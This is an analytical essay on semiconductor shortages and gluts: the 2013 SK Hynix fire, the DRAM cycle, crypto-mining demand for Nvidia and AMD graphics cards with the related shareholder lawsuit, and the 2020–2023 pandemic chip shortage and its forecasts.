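On 4 September 2013, a fire stopped production at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, which made more than 10% of the world's DRAM wafers. Spot prices rose by about 20% within a day, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2013), and were up 36% by 24 September (TrendForce, *Impact from SK Hynix’s Fire Incident Continues*, 2013). Contract prices rose by about 14% that month. Some computer makers still had four weeks to two months of DRAM in stock, but they were buying more in case supplies ran short (TrendForce, *SK Hynix’s Wuxi Plant Fire Accident Affects Q4 Supplies*, 2013).

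Nine days after the fire, TrendForce's *Major Fire Damages Wear Down SK Hynix’s Wafer Plant* (2013) estimated that repairs would take three to six months and reduce output by about 260,000 wafers, or two months of production. The forecast was close. The plant normally processed 130,000 wafers a month. According to Kuo (2013) in *SK Hynix’s Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage*, it processed 30,000 in October and 70,000 in November, and in December it was on course to reach full capacity by mid-January. If it produced almost nothing in the rest of September and met its December target of 100,000, it lost about 300,000 wafers.

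The world lost less DRAM than that, because SK Hynix switched production lines in South Korea from flash memory, which is used for storage, to DRAM. Chai estimated in *Global 4Q13 DRAM capacity to reduce 5.7%* that world capacity would be 5.7% lower in the fourth quarter than in the third.

By late November, contract prices were nearly 20% higher than before the fire. TrendForce had expected them to fall in the second half of the year, so the fire's effect was larger than the increase. Kuo predicted that the price of a 4-gigabyte memory module would fall from $33 to between $22 and $24 in 2014, after the plant recovered. Memory makers' profits suggest that prices stayed higher than Kuo predicted. Micron's annual accounts show that its gross margin rose from 20% in the fiscal year that ended just before the fire to 33% in the next.

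### The argument that the memory cycle was over

The DRAM industry had consolidated shortly before the fire. In a report from about 2012, reposted by TechPowerUp, TrendForce still described it as a "perfect competitive market" with a severe oversupply and record low prices. Elpida, the last large Japanese manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Micron bought it in 2013. After that, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made nearly all the world's DRAM.

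Memory prices fell again in 2015 but started rising in the second half of 2016. In the first quarter of 2017, contract prices of memory modules for personal computers rose by nearly 40%, according to TrendForce figures on TechPowerUp. Cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards in the same years, but phones and data centres used far more memory.

Many investors came to believe that memory would no longer go through booms and busts, and Micron told them in 2018 that more varied demand and slower supply growth had made the industry healthier. The argument was that three manufacturers would expand more cautiously than ten, that data centres would keep buying memory when sales of computers and phones were weak, and that supply could no longer surge without new fabs because each new generation of DRAM technology added fewer bits per wafer than the last.

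The first part has a sound economic basis. Suppose that each 1% increase in the world DRAM supply lowers the price by 1%. A manufacturer with a tenth of the market that sells another $100 of chips loses about $10 on its existing sales, because their price falls too. A manufacturer with a third of the market loses about $33, so it has less reason to expand. But its revenue still rises by about $67, and Micron's production costs in fiscal 2018 were only about $41 for every $100 of sales. At boom prices, even a company with a third of the market could expect to profit from expansion.

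Others expected the usual bust. In July 2017, the research firm Gartner forecast that the memory bubble would burst in 2019, as manufacturers added capacity. Later that year, New Electronics' *Semi sales set to surpass $400bn in 2018* described the boom as another turn of the same cycle. It cited an executive who had feared in 2002 that the chip industry might never resume its growth, which was a case of mistaking a bust for a permanent change.

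### The bust of 2019

Gartner was right about the timing. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip fell 64%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 in July 2019. World memory sales, including flash, fell from $158 billion in 2018 to $106 billion in 2019, according to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics. Micron's accounts, for fiscal years ending around the start of September, show how the cycle affected one of the three manufacturers.

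| Micron's fiscal year | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | Capital spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (low) | 8.2 | 12% | 1.7 |
| 2016 (low) | 12.4 | 20% | 5.8 |
| 2017 | 20.3 | 42% | 4.7 |
| 2018 (peak) | 30.4 | 59% | 8.9 |
| 2019 | 23.4 | 46% | 9.8 |
| 2020 (low) | 21.4 | 31% | 8.2 |
| 2023 (low) | 15.5 | −9% | 7.7 |

The predicted caution did not prevent the bust. Micron nearly doubled its capital spending between 2017 and 2018, and spent even more in 2019 while prices were collapsing. Data-centre demand wasn't steady either, because large cloud companies had stockpiled memory during the shortage and, from late 2018, used it up before ordering more.

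The claim about higher margins held for one cycle. Micron's lowest annual margin rose from 12% in 2012 to 20% in 2016 and 31% in 2020, although its sales also include flash memory, which had more manufacturers. In the next downturn memory makers sold at a loss, which a forecaster looking at those three figures might have ruled out. Aasholm (2024) writes in *Oops, we did it again! Memory Companies Investment Strategy* that all the memory companies were then making heavy losses. Aasholm adds that people in the industry find new reasons to think each downturn is different, but each turns out to be much like the others. The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 has revived the argument that the cycle is over.

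Slower technical progress was the part of the argument that held up best. In early October 2013, a month after the Wuxi fire, the contract price of 8 gigabits of DRAM was about $6.88. By July 2019 it had fallen to $2.94, a decline of about 14% a year, roughly half the 25–30% that had been normal in the 1990s. Because the period began in a shortage and ended in a glut, the underlying decline was probably even slower. On the old trend, the July 2019 price would have been between $0.86 and $1.29. A forecaster who correctly predicted a bust in 2019 but expected it to bring prices back to that trend would have forecast a price too low by a factor of two to three.

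## Cryptocurrency miners and graphics cards, 2013 to 2019

In 2017, while demand from phones and data centres was driving up memory prices, cryptocurrency miners bought so many graphics cards that gamers could not find them at the usual price. A graphics card is a circuit board built around a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD designed nearly all the GPUs used in these cards. The shortage came from the miners' extra demand, as no factory had lost output. The miners treated the cards as an investment, and most of them left the market when mining stopped being profitable.

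### Why mining demand depends on coin prices

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin or Ether keeps its record of payments on many computers at once. Miners add payments to the record by racing to solve a puzzle through trial and error, and the winner receives new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second made by all the machines mining a coin. The puzzle gets harder as more machines join, so miners as a group receive roughly the same number of coins each day however many of them compete. One card's daily revenue is therefore

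(card's hashrate ÷ total hashrate) × coins paid out per day × coin price.

Suppose miners together receive 20,000 coins a day, all their cards are equally fast, and each card costs $250 and uses $0.40 of electricity a day. Suppose also that miners keep buying cards until a new one takes as long to pay for itself as it did before the boom.

| Stage | Coin price | Cards mining | Daily revenue per card | Daily profit per card | Days to pay off a new card |
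|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $300 | 3 million | $2.00 | $1.60 | 156 |
| Coin price quadruples | $1,200 | 3 million | $8.00 | $7.60 | 33 |
| Miners have added 9 million cards | $1,200 | 12 million | $2.00 | $1.60 | 156 |
| Coin price falls by two-thirds | $400 | 12 million | $0.67 | $0.27 | 938 |
| Coin price halves again | $200 | 12 million | $0.33 | −$0.07 | never |

Miners' purchases of new cards depend on the change in the coin price rather than its level. Once 12 million cards are mining, purchases stop even if the coin stays at $1,200. At $400 the coin is still worth more than before the boom, but miners have no reason to buy more cards. They keep their cards running until the price falls below $240, when electricity costs more than the coins are worth. Many then sell their cards, which compete with new ones.

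Miners can also outbid gamers. In the second row of the table, a miner who paid $750 for the $250 card would still earn the money back in 99 days.

### AMD's boom and slump of 2013–14

AMD went through this cycle first. Most of the detail comes from shareholders who later sued Nvidia. Fletcher and Sanchez (2023), judges on opposite sides of the appeal, set out their claims in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*. According to the shareholders, Bitcoin's price rose sharply in the second half of 2013, and AMD's cards sold for up to three times their usual price. Five months after the peak, Bitcoin had lost more than 70% of its value. Miners stopped buying cards and sold their used ones at steep discounts, and AMD's revenue suffered.

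The shareholders' claim that miners wanted the cards for Bitcoin is doubtful. Jon Peddie Research (2017), a market research firm for computer graphics, reported that Bitcoin miners had begun switching from graphics cards to custom chips in 2011. The buyers of 2013 were probably mining newer coins such as Litecoin, whose prices moved with Bitcoin's. A forecaster who assumed that custom chips meant miners would stop buying graphics cards would have been wrong in 2013 and again in 2017.

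### Forecasts during the 2017 boom

Miners of Ether, a coin introduced in July 2015, relied on graphics cards because custom chips seemed unsuited to mining it. Ether passed $400 in June 2017 and $1,400 in January 2018, when it was up more than 13,000% from a year earlier. Nvidia's gaming revenue grew from $1.02 billion in February–April 2017 to $1.72 billion in the same months of 2018.

In May 2017 Nvidia introduced a card for miners that had no video functions. The company wanted to keep its ordinary cards for gamers, and miners would not be able to resell the new ones to gamers. Nvidia also reported sales of mining cards separately from gaming revenue, which seemed to show investors how much of its business depended on coin prices.

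Analysts remembered AMD's slump and asked Nvidia about mining on every earnings call. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026) records the company's answers. In August 2017 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said mining cards had brought in about $150 million that quarter and had met "the large majority" of miners' demand. In November he said the latest figure was about $70 million and called mining "small but not zero". Colette Kress, the finance chief, said miners were also buying gaming cards but the amount was difficult to quantify.

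In December 2017 Jon Peddie Research forecast that mining demand would taper off by the end of the year and fall to a very small share of sales in 2018. It used the number of graphics cards bought per new computer to estimate that miners had bought 4.6 million cards, for $1.05 billion, since early 2015.

The forecast was right about 2018 as a whole but put the start of the decline too early. Ether kept rising until January, and in February Kress said that demand from miners had exceeded Nvidia's expectations. Sales of Nvidia's mining cards peaked at $289 million between February and April 2018, then fell by 94% to $18 million in the next three months. The firm had also made its forecast depend on the value of Ether and Bitcoin. That was correct, given how mining works, but users of the forecast then had to predict coin prices, which was harder.

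The firm predicted card prices less accurately. After data for the end of 2017 came in, Peddie again predicted, in *Jon Peddie Research Adds Cryptomining to its Data*, that miners would buy less because electricity and cards were becoming more expensive. He did not expect card prices to drop soon. By May 2018, Kress was reporting that prices had begun to return to normal.

### Nvidia's excess stock

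Nvidia was still trying to increase supply when the boom ended. In late March 2018 Huang said the company had to "build a whole lot more" cards and was nowhere near meeting demand. By then ether had fallen below $400, more than 70% below its peak. Production usually took four to six months, so any extra cards Nvidia ordered then would have reached shops between late July and late September.

In August Nvidia said that it expected no further revenue from mining, and reported that its inventory had grown by 37% in a quarter. Huang was not worried about channel inventory, the cards that distributors and shops were holding, and told analysts, "We are the masters at managing our channel."

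On 15 November 2018 Nvidia admitted that it had misjudged the situation. Takahashi reports in *Nvidia CEO* that more than 12 weeks' worth of mid-range cards had piled up, which the company needed one or two quarters to clear. It planned to ship almost no mid-range cards in the following quarter, which would cost it about $600 million in revenue. It forecast total revenue of $2.7 billion, 7% less than a year earlier. Its share price fell 28.5% in two trading days.

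Huang said that he was as surprised as anyone. He said shops had been slow to cut prices and gamers had then been slow to start buying again. Analysts at Morgan Stanley suspected that miners had bought more cards in late 2017 and early 2018 than Nvidia had indicated, and that the company had then oversupplied shops. Both explanations may be partly right, because a stock of cards lasts longer once miners stop buying. If miners had been buying a quarter of all cards, a nine-week stock would last 12 weeks once they stopped.

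The shortage was cyclical but short. Mining demand was strong for about 15 months, and the excess stock took perhaps another six to nine months to clear. No manufacturer had to build a fab to end it. A forecaster predicting hardware prices over five years could have treated the shortage as transitory, but one who extrapolated Nvidia's gaming revenue from early 2018 would have been badly wrong within a year.

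### Estimating miners' purchases from the hashrate

Nvidia did not publish how many gaming cards miners had bought, so outsiders had to estimate it. The shareholders hired the Prysm Group, an economic consulting firm, which started from the hashrate. Every guess has to come from a machine, so an increase in the hashrate gives a rough idea of how many machines miners have added. Fletcher describes the calculation step by step:

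1. Prysm took the three most popular coins that people mined with GPUs and compared the highest hashrate in each quarter with the highest in the previous quarter.
2. It divided the increase by the hashrate of a single GTX 1060, a cheap Nvidia gaming card. The result was about 16.9 million cards.
3. It assumed that Nvidia had supplied 69% of them, or about 11.7 million.
4. It multiplied that number by the card's list price, less 33% for the retailer's markup. This came to $1.728 billion for the five quarters from May 2017 to July 2018, or about $148 per card.

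Nvidia had reported $602 million from mining cards over those five quarters. Prysm concluded that the other $1.126 billion came from gaming cards.

| Period | Mining cards, as reported ($ million) | Gaming cards sold to miners, Prysm's estimate ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2017 | 150 | 199 | 349 |
| August–October 2017 | 70 | 229 | 299 |
| November 2017–January 2018 | 75 | 466 | 541 |
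| February–July 2018 (two quarters) | 307 | 232 | 539 |
| All five quarters | 602 | 1,126 | 1,728 |

By this estimate, miners accounted for 17% of Nvidia's gaming revenue in May to July 2017 and about 15% in the next quarter. (Fletcher writes at one point that the share in the first of these quarters was about half, which does not match the shareholders' own figure.)

Some of Prysm's choices make the estimate too low. It counted only three coins, and it assumed that miners kept every old card running, although some must have worn out and needed replacing. The 33% deduction is also more than three times the usual retail markup.

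Other choices could make the estimate too high. Hashrate from gamers who mined at night with cards they already owned, or from any custom chips on the three networks, required no new graphics card purchases. The choice of the GTX 1060 could make the estimate too high or too low, because miners who used faster cards needed fewer of them but paid more for each. Revenue depends on the price per unit of hashrate, and miners had good reason to choose cards that kept it low.

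Nvidia's market share matters more than any of these. Each ten percentage points changes the estimate of its revenue from miners by about $250 million. If Nvidia's share was 50%, it earned $1.25 billion from miners, including $650 million from gaming cards. At 40%, the gaming-card part is $400 million, and at 24% it is zero. Prysm took its 69% from Jon Peddie Research's estimates for August 2016 to January 2017, before the boom. It also had RBC's estimate of 75% and an internal Nvidia study that put the company's share above 70% in China. But Peddie named AMD as the main beneficiary of mining sales in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with a 69% share for Nvidia.

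Peddie's count was much lower than Prysm's. He estimated that miners bought just over 3 million cards in 2017, for $776 million. If Nvidia's average price did not change, about 11.6 million of Prysm's 16.9 million cards date from May 2017 to January 2018. For 3 million cards to produce the same hashrate as those 11.6 million, each would have to be almost four times as fast as a GTX 1060, and few cards on sale in 2017 were that fast.

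Nvidia's China study, which its sales staff prepared in September 2017, also suggests that Peddie's count was too low. One slide put sales of gaming cards to Chinese miners at 1.5 million between January and September, and another put sales of mining cards there at about 486,000 by July. Together these make 2 million cards from one manufacturer in one country in nine months. If AMD sold more than Nvidia that year, as Peddie thought, the world total must have been above 4 million.

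The same study fits Prysm's figures fairly well. At $148 per card, Prysm's $349 million for May to July 2017 equals about 2.4 million Nvidia cards worldwide. The study shows about 1.3 million in China over roughly the same months, or just over half. That is consistent with a former employee's statement that China brought in more revenue than Nvidia's other four regions combined. The comparison is only partly independent because Prysm used the study for its market share. Nvidia also argued that nobody had explained where the study's numbers came from.

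RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank with no connection to the shareholders, estimated in January 2019 that Nvidia had earned $1.95 billion from mining over the six quarters from February 2017 to July 2018, $1.35 billion more than it had reported. Fletcher scaled this difference down to five quarters and got $1.125 billion, almost exactly Prysm's figure. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because scaling by five-sixths assumes that miners bought as much in early 2017, before most of the boom, as in an average later quarter. RBC also assumed a larger market share than Prysm did. Both estimates put miners' spending on Nvidia's cards far above what the company had reported, but the shareholders did not explain RBC's method, so it may have had the same weaknesses as Prysm's.

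### The shareholders' lawsuit

No court has found Prysm's estimate to be correct, although judges have discussed it at length. The district court dismissed the case twice before an appeals court revived most of it in August 2023, by two votes to one. At that stage judges must assume that properly pleaded allegations are true, so Fletcher ruled only that the shareholders had described a plausible fraud in enough detail for the case to proceed.

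Sanchez, who dissented, objected that Prysm had seen no internal Nvidia data and that nobody outside Jon Peddie Research could check how the firm had estimated market shares. He also noted that the shareholders had changed their source for the market share after their first defeat, yet Prysm's result had stayed the same. He thought the China study supported Nvidia's public statements, because by July 2017 mining cards made up 73% of Nvidia's sales to Chinese miners. Fletcher replied that gaming cards had outsold mining cards over the four months the slide covered. According to Prysm's figures, gaming cards also outsold mining cards worldwide in the next two quarters, by more than three to one and then six to one.

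Nvidia argued that it had told investors all along that miners were buying gaming cards, and that it could not tell how many. Huang pointed out that a gamer might use a card to mine while asleep, so even the buyer's purpose was unclear. The company blamed the excess stock on changes in prices and demand after August 2018, which it said it could not have disclosed earlier.

In May 2022, however, the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2022), found that Nvidia had information showing that mining was driving much of the growth in its gaming sales, and had left this out of two quarterly reports. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

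The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal in the shareholders' case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding it, as Kessler Topaz's *KTMC Secures Class Certification Victory for NVIDIA Investors* reports. In March 2026 the district court allowed the shareholders to sue as a group, again without ruling on fraud. Nvidia had to prove that its statements had no effect at all on the share price, and it failed, partly because several analysts had linked the bad news of November 2018 to what the company had said about mining. Also counting against Nvidia was an internal email in which its head of investor relations suggested, shortly before the announcement, that the market wasn't expecting worse results partly because of the company's own comments about keeping mining separate from gaming.

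The order also shows that Nvidia did estimate its sales of gaming cards to miners, although the court blacked out the amounts. Nvidia's estimates for February to April 2018 support Kress's statement at the time that mining cards had met most of miners' demand, as do Prysm's figures for February to July 2018. Over the whole boom, however, an expert for the shareholders found that outside analysts' estimates were on average well below Nvidia's internal one.

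On 24 November 2026 the shareholders asked the court to approve a $290 million settlement, according to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by BLB&G, one of their law firms. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* that Nvidia denies wrongdoing and says its insurers will pay most of the money. A first hearing is due on 4 February 2027. If the judge approves the settlement, there will be no trial to establish how much miners bought.

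### Evidence available in early 2018

Prysm did its analysis after the crash, but a forecaster could have done most of it in February 2018. Websites continuously published each network's hashrate, and card owners had measured how fast each model mined. List prices were public, and Nvidia announced its sales of mining cards every quarter. The forecaster would have had to guess the retailer's markup, but a wrong guess would have changed the result by perhaps a third.

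The missing input was Nvidia's market share. The China study was secret, and Jon Peddie Research's figures were old and came from a model that outsiders could not inspect. A cautious forecaster might have tried any share from 40% to 75%. With Prysm's other assumptions, that range puts Nvidia's revenue from miners between May 2017 and January 2018 at $690 million to $1.29 billion. The company had reported $295 million from mining cards. Even the lowest share implies that miners spent more on Nvidia's gaming cards than on its mining cards, contrary to what Huang had said in August.

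Some analysts had reached similar estimates. Nvidia's expert collected the highest published estimates of mining's share of gaming revenue, which were 12.6% for May to July 2017, 19.2% for the next quarter and 25.3% for the one after. Prysm's figures for the first two quarters are 17% and about 15%. The district court gave the analysts' estimates little weight because the expert had picked the highest and many analysts had published much lower ones. They still show that someone without inside information could estimate mining's share roughly correctly.

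From January 2018, Nvidia's software licence banned the use of gaming cards in data centres but made an exception for "blockchain processing", which includes mining. Nvidia evidently wanted to keep selling gaming cards to companies that mined in data centres.

A forecaster could not have used any of this to predict when miners would stop buying. The hashrate shows how many cards miners have already added, and Nvidia's sales of mining cards were highest in the quarter when Ether fell below $400. Ether's price was the earliest signal, since it peaked in January 2018, about four months before those sales collapsed and ten months before Nvidia admitted to the excess stock. But an earlier fall in the price had not ended the boom. Ether passed $400 in June 2017, fell about 30% to as low as $276 in the quarter that began in November, and then rose fivefold by January. A forecaster who took the first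 drop as the end of the boom would have missed the three months in which, by Prysm's estimate, miners bought the most.

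## The pandemic chip shortage, 2020 to 2023

The chip shortage that emerged at the end of 2020 had many causes and spread to nearly every kind of chip, whereas the graphics card glut of 2018 arose when one group of buyers left one market. Car makers suffered most. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates that a lack of chips reduced their 2021 output by more than 9.5 million vehicles, about a tenth of a normal year's production. The firm compared manufacturers' announcements with its own estimates of what they had planned to build, so the total depends on how realistic those plans were.

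Different chips ran short for different reasons and became available again at different times. By the summer of 2022 memory makers were scaling back expansion for lack of buyers, yet car makers were still losing production to chip shortages a year later. Most forecasters nevertheless gave a single date for the end of the shortage.

### Causes

Some of the first extra orders came from companies that feared losing access to chips. In May 2020 the US government barred Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, from buying chips made with American technology, and gave suppliers 120 days to comply. Huawei stockpiled chips before the deadline (Barrett, 2021, *This is how the global chip shortage will end*), while other Chinese phone makers ordered more, hoping to take its customers. Huawei and its rivals must have ordered some of these chips for the same future phone sales.

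People working and studying at home were also buying computers. PC sales in early 2021 were more than 50% higher than a year earlier, and cloud companies bought 30% more data-centre chips, according to Stewart, Hamling and colleagues in *My kingdom for a chip*, a forecast for 2022 by the consulting firm Deloitte.

Car makers cancelled chip orders because they expected the pandemic to depress sales for longer than it did. When sales recovered, they had to wait behind the electronics companies that had taken their place in line. Barrett writes that Toyota, which had lost months of production after the 2011 earthquake, started stockpiling early and was still coping well in May 2021. By September, even Toyota was planning to cut its worldwide production by 40%.

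Two fires and a winter storm reduced the existing supply of chips. A fire damaged an Asahi Kasei chip plant in Japan in October 2020, and a winter storm closed three chip plants in Austin, Texas, in February 2021. In March another fire hit Renesas, a maker of car microcontrollers whose production the 2011 earthquake had also stopped. Renesas expected to need at least 100 days to return to normal production.

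These losses were limited and repairable, like those in earlier accidents, but this time buyers had almost nothing in stock. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) draws on more than 150 responses from chip producers and buyers. The buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' use in 2019 to less than five in 2021. A chip plant that closed for two or three weeks could therefore stop its customers' factories too.

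The most persistent cause was a lack of capacity for older chips. According to Gartner's *Global Chip Shortage Expected to Persist Until Second Quarter of 2022* (2021), the shortage started with microcontrollers and the chips that manage power or drive displays. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, produced these on old 8-inch wafer lines that had little room to expand. The Department of Commerce found the worst shortages in microcontrollers, in optoelectronic chips, which emit or detect light, and in analog chips, which handle power and continuous signals such as those from sensors. Many of these chips are made with 40 to 250 nanometre processes, which are much older than the 3 to 7 nanometre processes used for the most advanced processors. Manufacturers were putting most of their investment into the advanced processes.

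A small rise in demand was enough to exceed what fabs could make. They had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, the department reported, and median demand for the chips that buyers named was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said that the industry had been growing by about 5% a year before the pandemic, according to TechRadar's *Intel CEO again warns that chip shortage will last until 2023*. Two years at that rate would have raised demand by about 10%, so demand in 2021 was at most about 6% above the pre-pandemic trend.

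In April 2021, a Wedbush Securities analyst told the BBC a much higher figure, that demand was probably 25% above what anyone would have expected. One possible reason for the difference is that orders at the time included many chips that buyers did not need.

Buyers also wanted to refill their stocks. Going from five days' supply back to 40 takes 35 days' worth of chips, almost 10% of a year's use, and buyers who had just been through a shortage probably wanted more than 40. These orders look the same to a supplier as growing demand, but they stop once stocks are refilled.

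Several of these causes would fade without any new factories. Damaged plants would restart, companies needed to build up their stockpiles only once, and a family that bought a laptop in 2020 would not need another for years. The shortage of older production lines would last until companies built more or demand for the chips made on them fell. A forecaster who worked out in 2021 which causes affected which chips could therefore have expected PC and phone chips to recover first, and microcontrollers and analog chips last.

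### Predictions of when it would end

In April 2021 Chuck Robbins, Cisco's chief executive, said that the industry had "another six months to get through the short term". He expected supply to keep improving over the next 12 to 18 months as manufacturers added capacity, but the headline of the BBC's *Cisco says computer chip shortage to last six months* leaves this out. Robbins also suspected that frightened customers were placing multiple orders, according to Channelweb's *'A big problem': Cisco CEO predicts another six months of chip shortages*. Cisco had seen the same behaviour before its collapse in 2001.

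Gartner expected the supply of most chips to return to normal by the second quarter of 2022, but thought substrates, the layers that connect a chip to its circuit board, might stay scarce until the end of that year.

Gelsinger expected a longer shortage and pushed back his predicted end date as it went on. In spring 2021 he predicted that it would last a "couple of years". In July he said it would bottom out in the second half of the year and that the industry would need another one to two years to catch up, according to ITPro's *Intel warns global chip shortage could last until 2023*. By October he expected no balance until 2023, but thought that the shortage was at its worst and that every quarter of 2022 would be a little better. He reasoned that demand growth had jumped from 5% to 20% a year and that new capacity takes about three years to build. Intel was also planning new fabs and stood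 to gain from the $52 billion in subsidies that Congress was considering, so a long shortage helped its case.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, was more optimistic. In September 2021 she said the shortage would begin to recede by the second half of 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD CEO*. PC Gamer's *AMD CEO Dr. Lisa Su is optimistic the chip shortage will ease* reported her reasoning that a new plant takes 18 to 24 months to build and that companies had started investing perhaps a year earlier. On that schedule, the first plants would open between March and September 2022. Wccftech's *AMD CEO, Lisa Su, Expects Chip Shortages To Continue* reported that Su also said this cycle was different from earlier ones.

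The same month, the research firm IDC predicted in *Semiconductor market to grow by 17.3% in 2021* (2021) that the shortage of car chips would ease by the end of 2021 and that chip supply would match demand by the middle of 2022. It said overcapacity was possible in 2023, when larger expansions would be coming into use.

Deloitte made an unusually specific forecast in late 2021. Customers had been waiting 20 to 52 weeks for many chips in the middle of that year. Stewart and colleagues predicted that waits would fall to 10 to 20 weeks by the end of 2022, and that the industry would be in balance by early 2023. The shortage would then have lasted about 24 months, which they noted was similar to the shortage of 2008–09. They expected the most advanced chips to stay scarce well into 2022, because few fabs could make them and many customers wanted them, and thought older chips might recover sooner.

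Analysts at Morningstar, an investment research firm, predicted in December 2021 that the shortage would end around 2024 and turn into a glut. They expected new demand from 5G phones and Bitcoin mining to use only 40% of the capacity that manufacturers planned to add, as Barrett (2022) reports in *How Intel squandered the boom in chip demand*.

Early in 2022, General Motors, Ford and Hyundai expected chip supply to ease in the second half of the year, but the head of Infineon, a German manufacturer of car chips, said the limits on supply were "far from over" (*Two years later, are we finally reaching the end*, 2022).

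At the end of April 2022, Gelsinger moved his forecast for the end of the shortage to 2024. He told CNBC that chip makers could no longer get enough manufacturing equipment, so new fabs would be slower to start up (quoted in Engadget's *Intel CEO says chip shortage could continue until 2024*). On an earnings call the day before, he had said that Intel's own fabs were close to meeting demand for the first time in years, according to a news story reposted by Techyes as *Chip shortage intel ceo 2024*. Intel sold mainly to PC and server makers, so Gelsinger had early evidence that the shortage was ending for some chips when he extended his forecast for all of them.

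### Lead times during the glut of 2022

Journalists and investors followed the shortage through a monthly average of chip lead times from Susquehanna Financial Group, an investment firm. The average rose from 13.6 weeks in May 2020 to a record 27.1 weeks in May 2022 (fDi Intelligence, 2022). Most of the rise had happened by December 2021, when the average was 25.8 weeks (Bloomberg, 2022).

The memory market turned down in about the month when the average peaked. On 30 June 2022 Micron told analysts that near-term demand had dropped significantly late in the quarter that ended on 2 June. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the company expected PC sales to fall by about 10% that year. But Micron had record sales to car makers and industrial customers in the same quarter, according to its *Fiscal Q3 2022 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022).

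| Month in 2022 | Average lead time (weeks) | News from PC and memory companies |
|---|---|---|
| May | 27.1 | Micron sees a sharp drop in demand for memory |
| August | 26.8 | Dell, in early September, describes PC supply as largely back to normal |
| September | 26.3 | Samsung expects second-half chip sales below its April forecast |
| October | 25.5 | Intel plans to cut costs by up to $10 billion by 2025 |

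By November, the warehouses of PC and phone companies were full of chips, according to an industry official cited in *Fast-shrinking chip lead time clouds semiconductor industry's future* (KED Global, 2022). TrendForce expected DRAM prices to fall by 13–18% that quarter. Micron's chief executive called the oversupply "unprecedented", and SK Hynix was preparing to process fewer wafers.

SemiMedia reported in *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023) that Susquehanna's average chip lead time was still about 24 weeks in December 2022, only 11% below its peak. Before the pandemic, it had been 10 to 15 weeks. A forecaster who relied on this average would have concluded that the shortage had barely eased, even though memory makers had begun to run out of buyers seven months earlier.

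Lead times fell mainly because demand fell. Susquehanna analyst Christopher Rolland told fDi Intelligence that new capacity had contributed less, since much of it was not due until 2023 or later. Su's forecast of relief in the second half of 2022 was therefore correct, at least for PC chips, but mostly because demand weakened rather than because new plants opened. If PC demand had stayed strong, the new plants would probably have brought relief later than she expected.

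### Why the average misled

The average lead time for chips can stay almost the same while lead times for different types move in opposite directions. Suppose half of all chip types have a lead time of 20 weeks and the other half 34, for an average of 27. If the first group falls to a normal 12 weeks while the second rises to 40, the average falls only to 26. Something like this happened in 2022. Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022) describes normal supply for PCs alongside long waits for microcontrollers, power management chips and optoelectronics.

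The average also left out much of the market. TechPowerUp pointed out that Susquehanna's data came from distributors, so they were unlikely to reflect the supply of large companies with long-term contracts. PC makers buy most of their memory and processors under such contracts, so the chips that were in surplus first were probably underrepresented.

Distributors also had a reason to quote long waits after supply improved. Once buyers hear that waits are shorter, they need fewer chips on order and can cancel duplicate orders. SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) reported Susquehanna's view that distributors were reluctant to shorten their quotes for this reason, and that real waits might be falling faster than the figures.

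Lead times peaked earlier in Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner*, which uses data from LevaData, a seller of purchasing software. The average lead time in this data was 27 weeks in January 2023, nine weeks less than at the peak in January 2022. The peak was therefore about 36 weeks, nine weeks longer than Susquehanna's and four months earlier. Bain's average fell by a quarter over that year, more than twice as much as Susquehanna's had fallen from its own peak by the start of 2023.

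The two series most likely peaked at different times because the firms averaged different chips and different buyers. Distributors' reluctance to quote shorter waits may also have delayed the peak in Susquehanna's data. Its average rose by only 1.3 weeks between December 2021 and May 2022, and when a series is that flat, a small difference in the sample can move the peak by months. Susquehanna had also just changed its method and revised its past figures, so a forecaster could not safely compare the new numbers with those in older news reports. Still, in both series, waits had stopped growing quickly by early 2022.

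### When each shortage ended

By the summer of 2022, memory and most PC processors were plentiful, but other processors were still scarce, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Many FPGAs come from old production lines. Jabil, which builds electronics for other companies, described their supply as "very severe" in its guide for the fourth quarter of 2022 because of limited capacity at 40, 55 and 180 nanometres. Intel was rationing all its FPGAs except Stratix 10 and Agilex, two of its most advanced families. The older chips stayed scarce, which is the opposite of what Deloitte had predicted.

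FPGA supply recovered about a year after memory. Intel planned to lift its rationing and its ban on cancelling orders in mid-July 2023, according to Jabil's guide for the third quarter. Lead times for several of the older families were still around 26 weeks.

S&P Global Mobility estimates that car makers lost production of another 3 million vehicles in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. By July 2023 it considered the car makers' shortage mostly over, as MarkLines' *Timely Resolution of Automotive Semiconductor Shortage* had predicted in January. In the fourth quarter of 2023, eight types of car chip had lead times below 16 weeks, the normal level before the pandemic, but five still did not, according to TechInsights' *Automotive Semiconductor Lead Times*. Lead times for processors and controllers were still almost 22 weeks.

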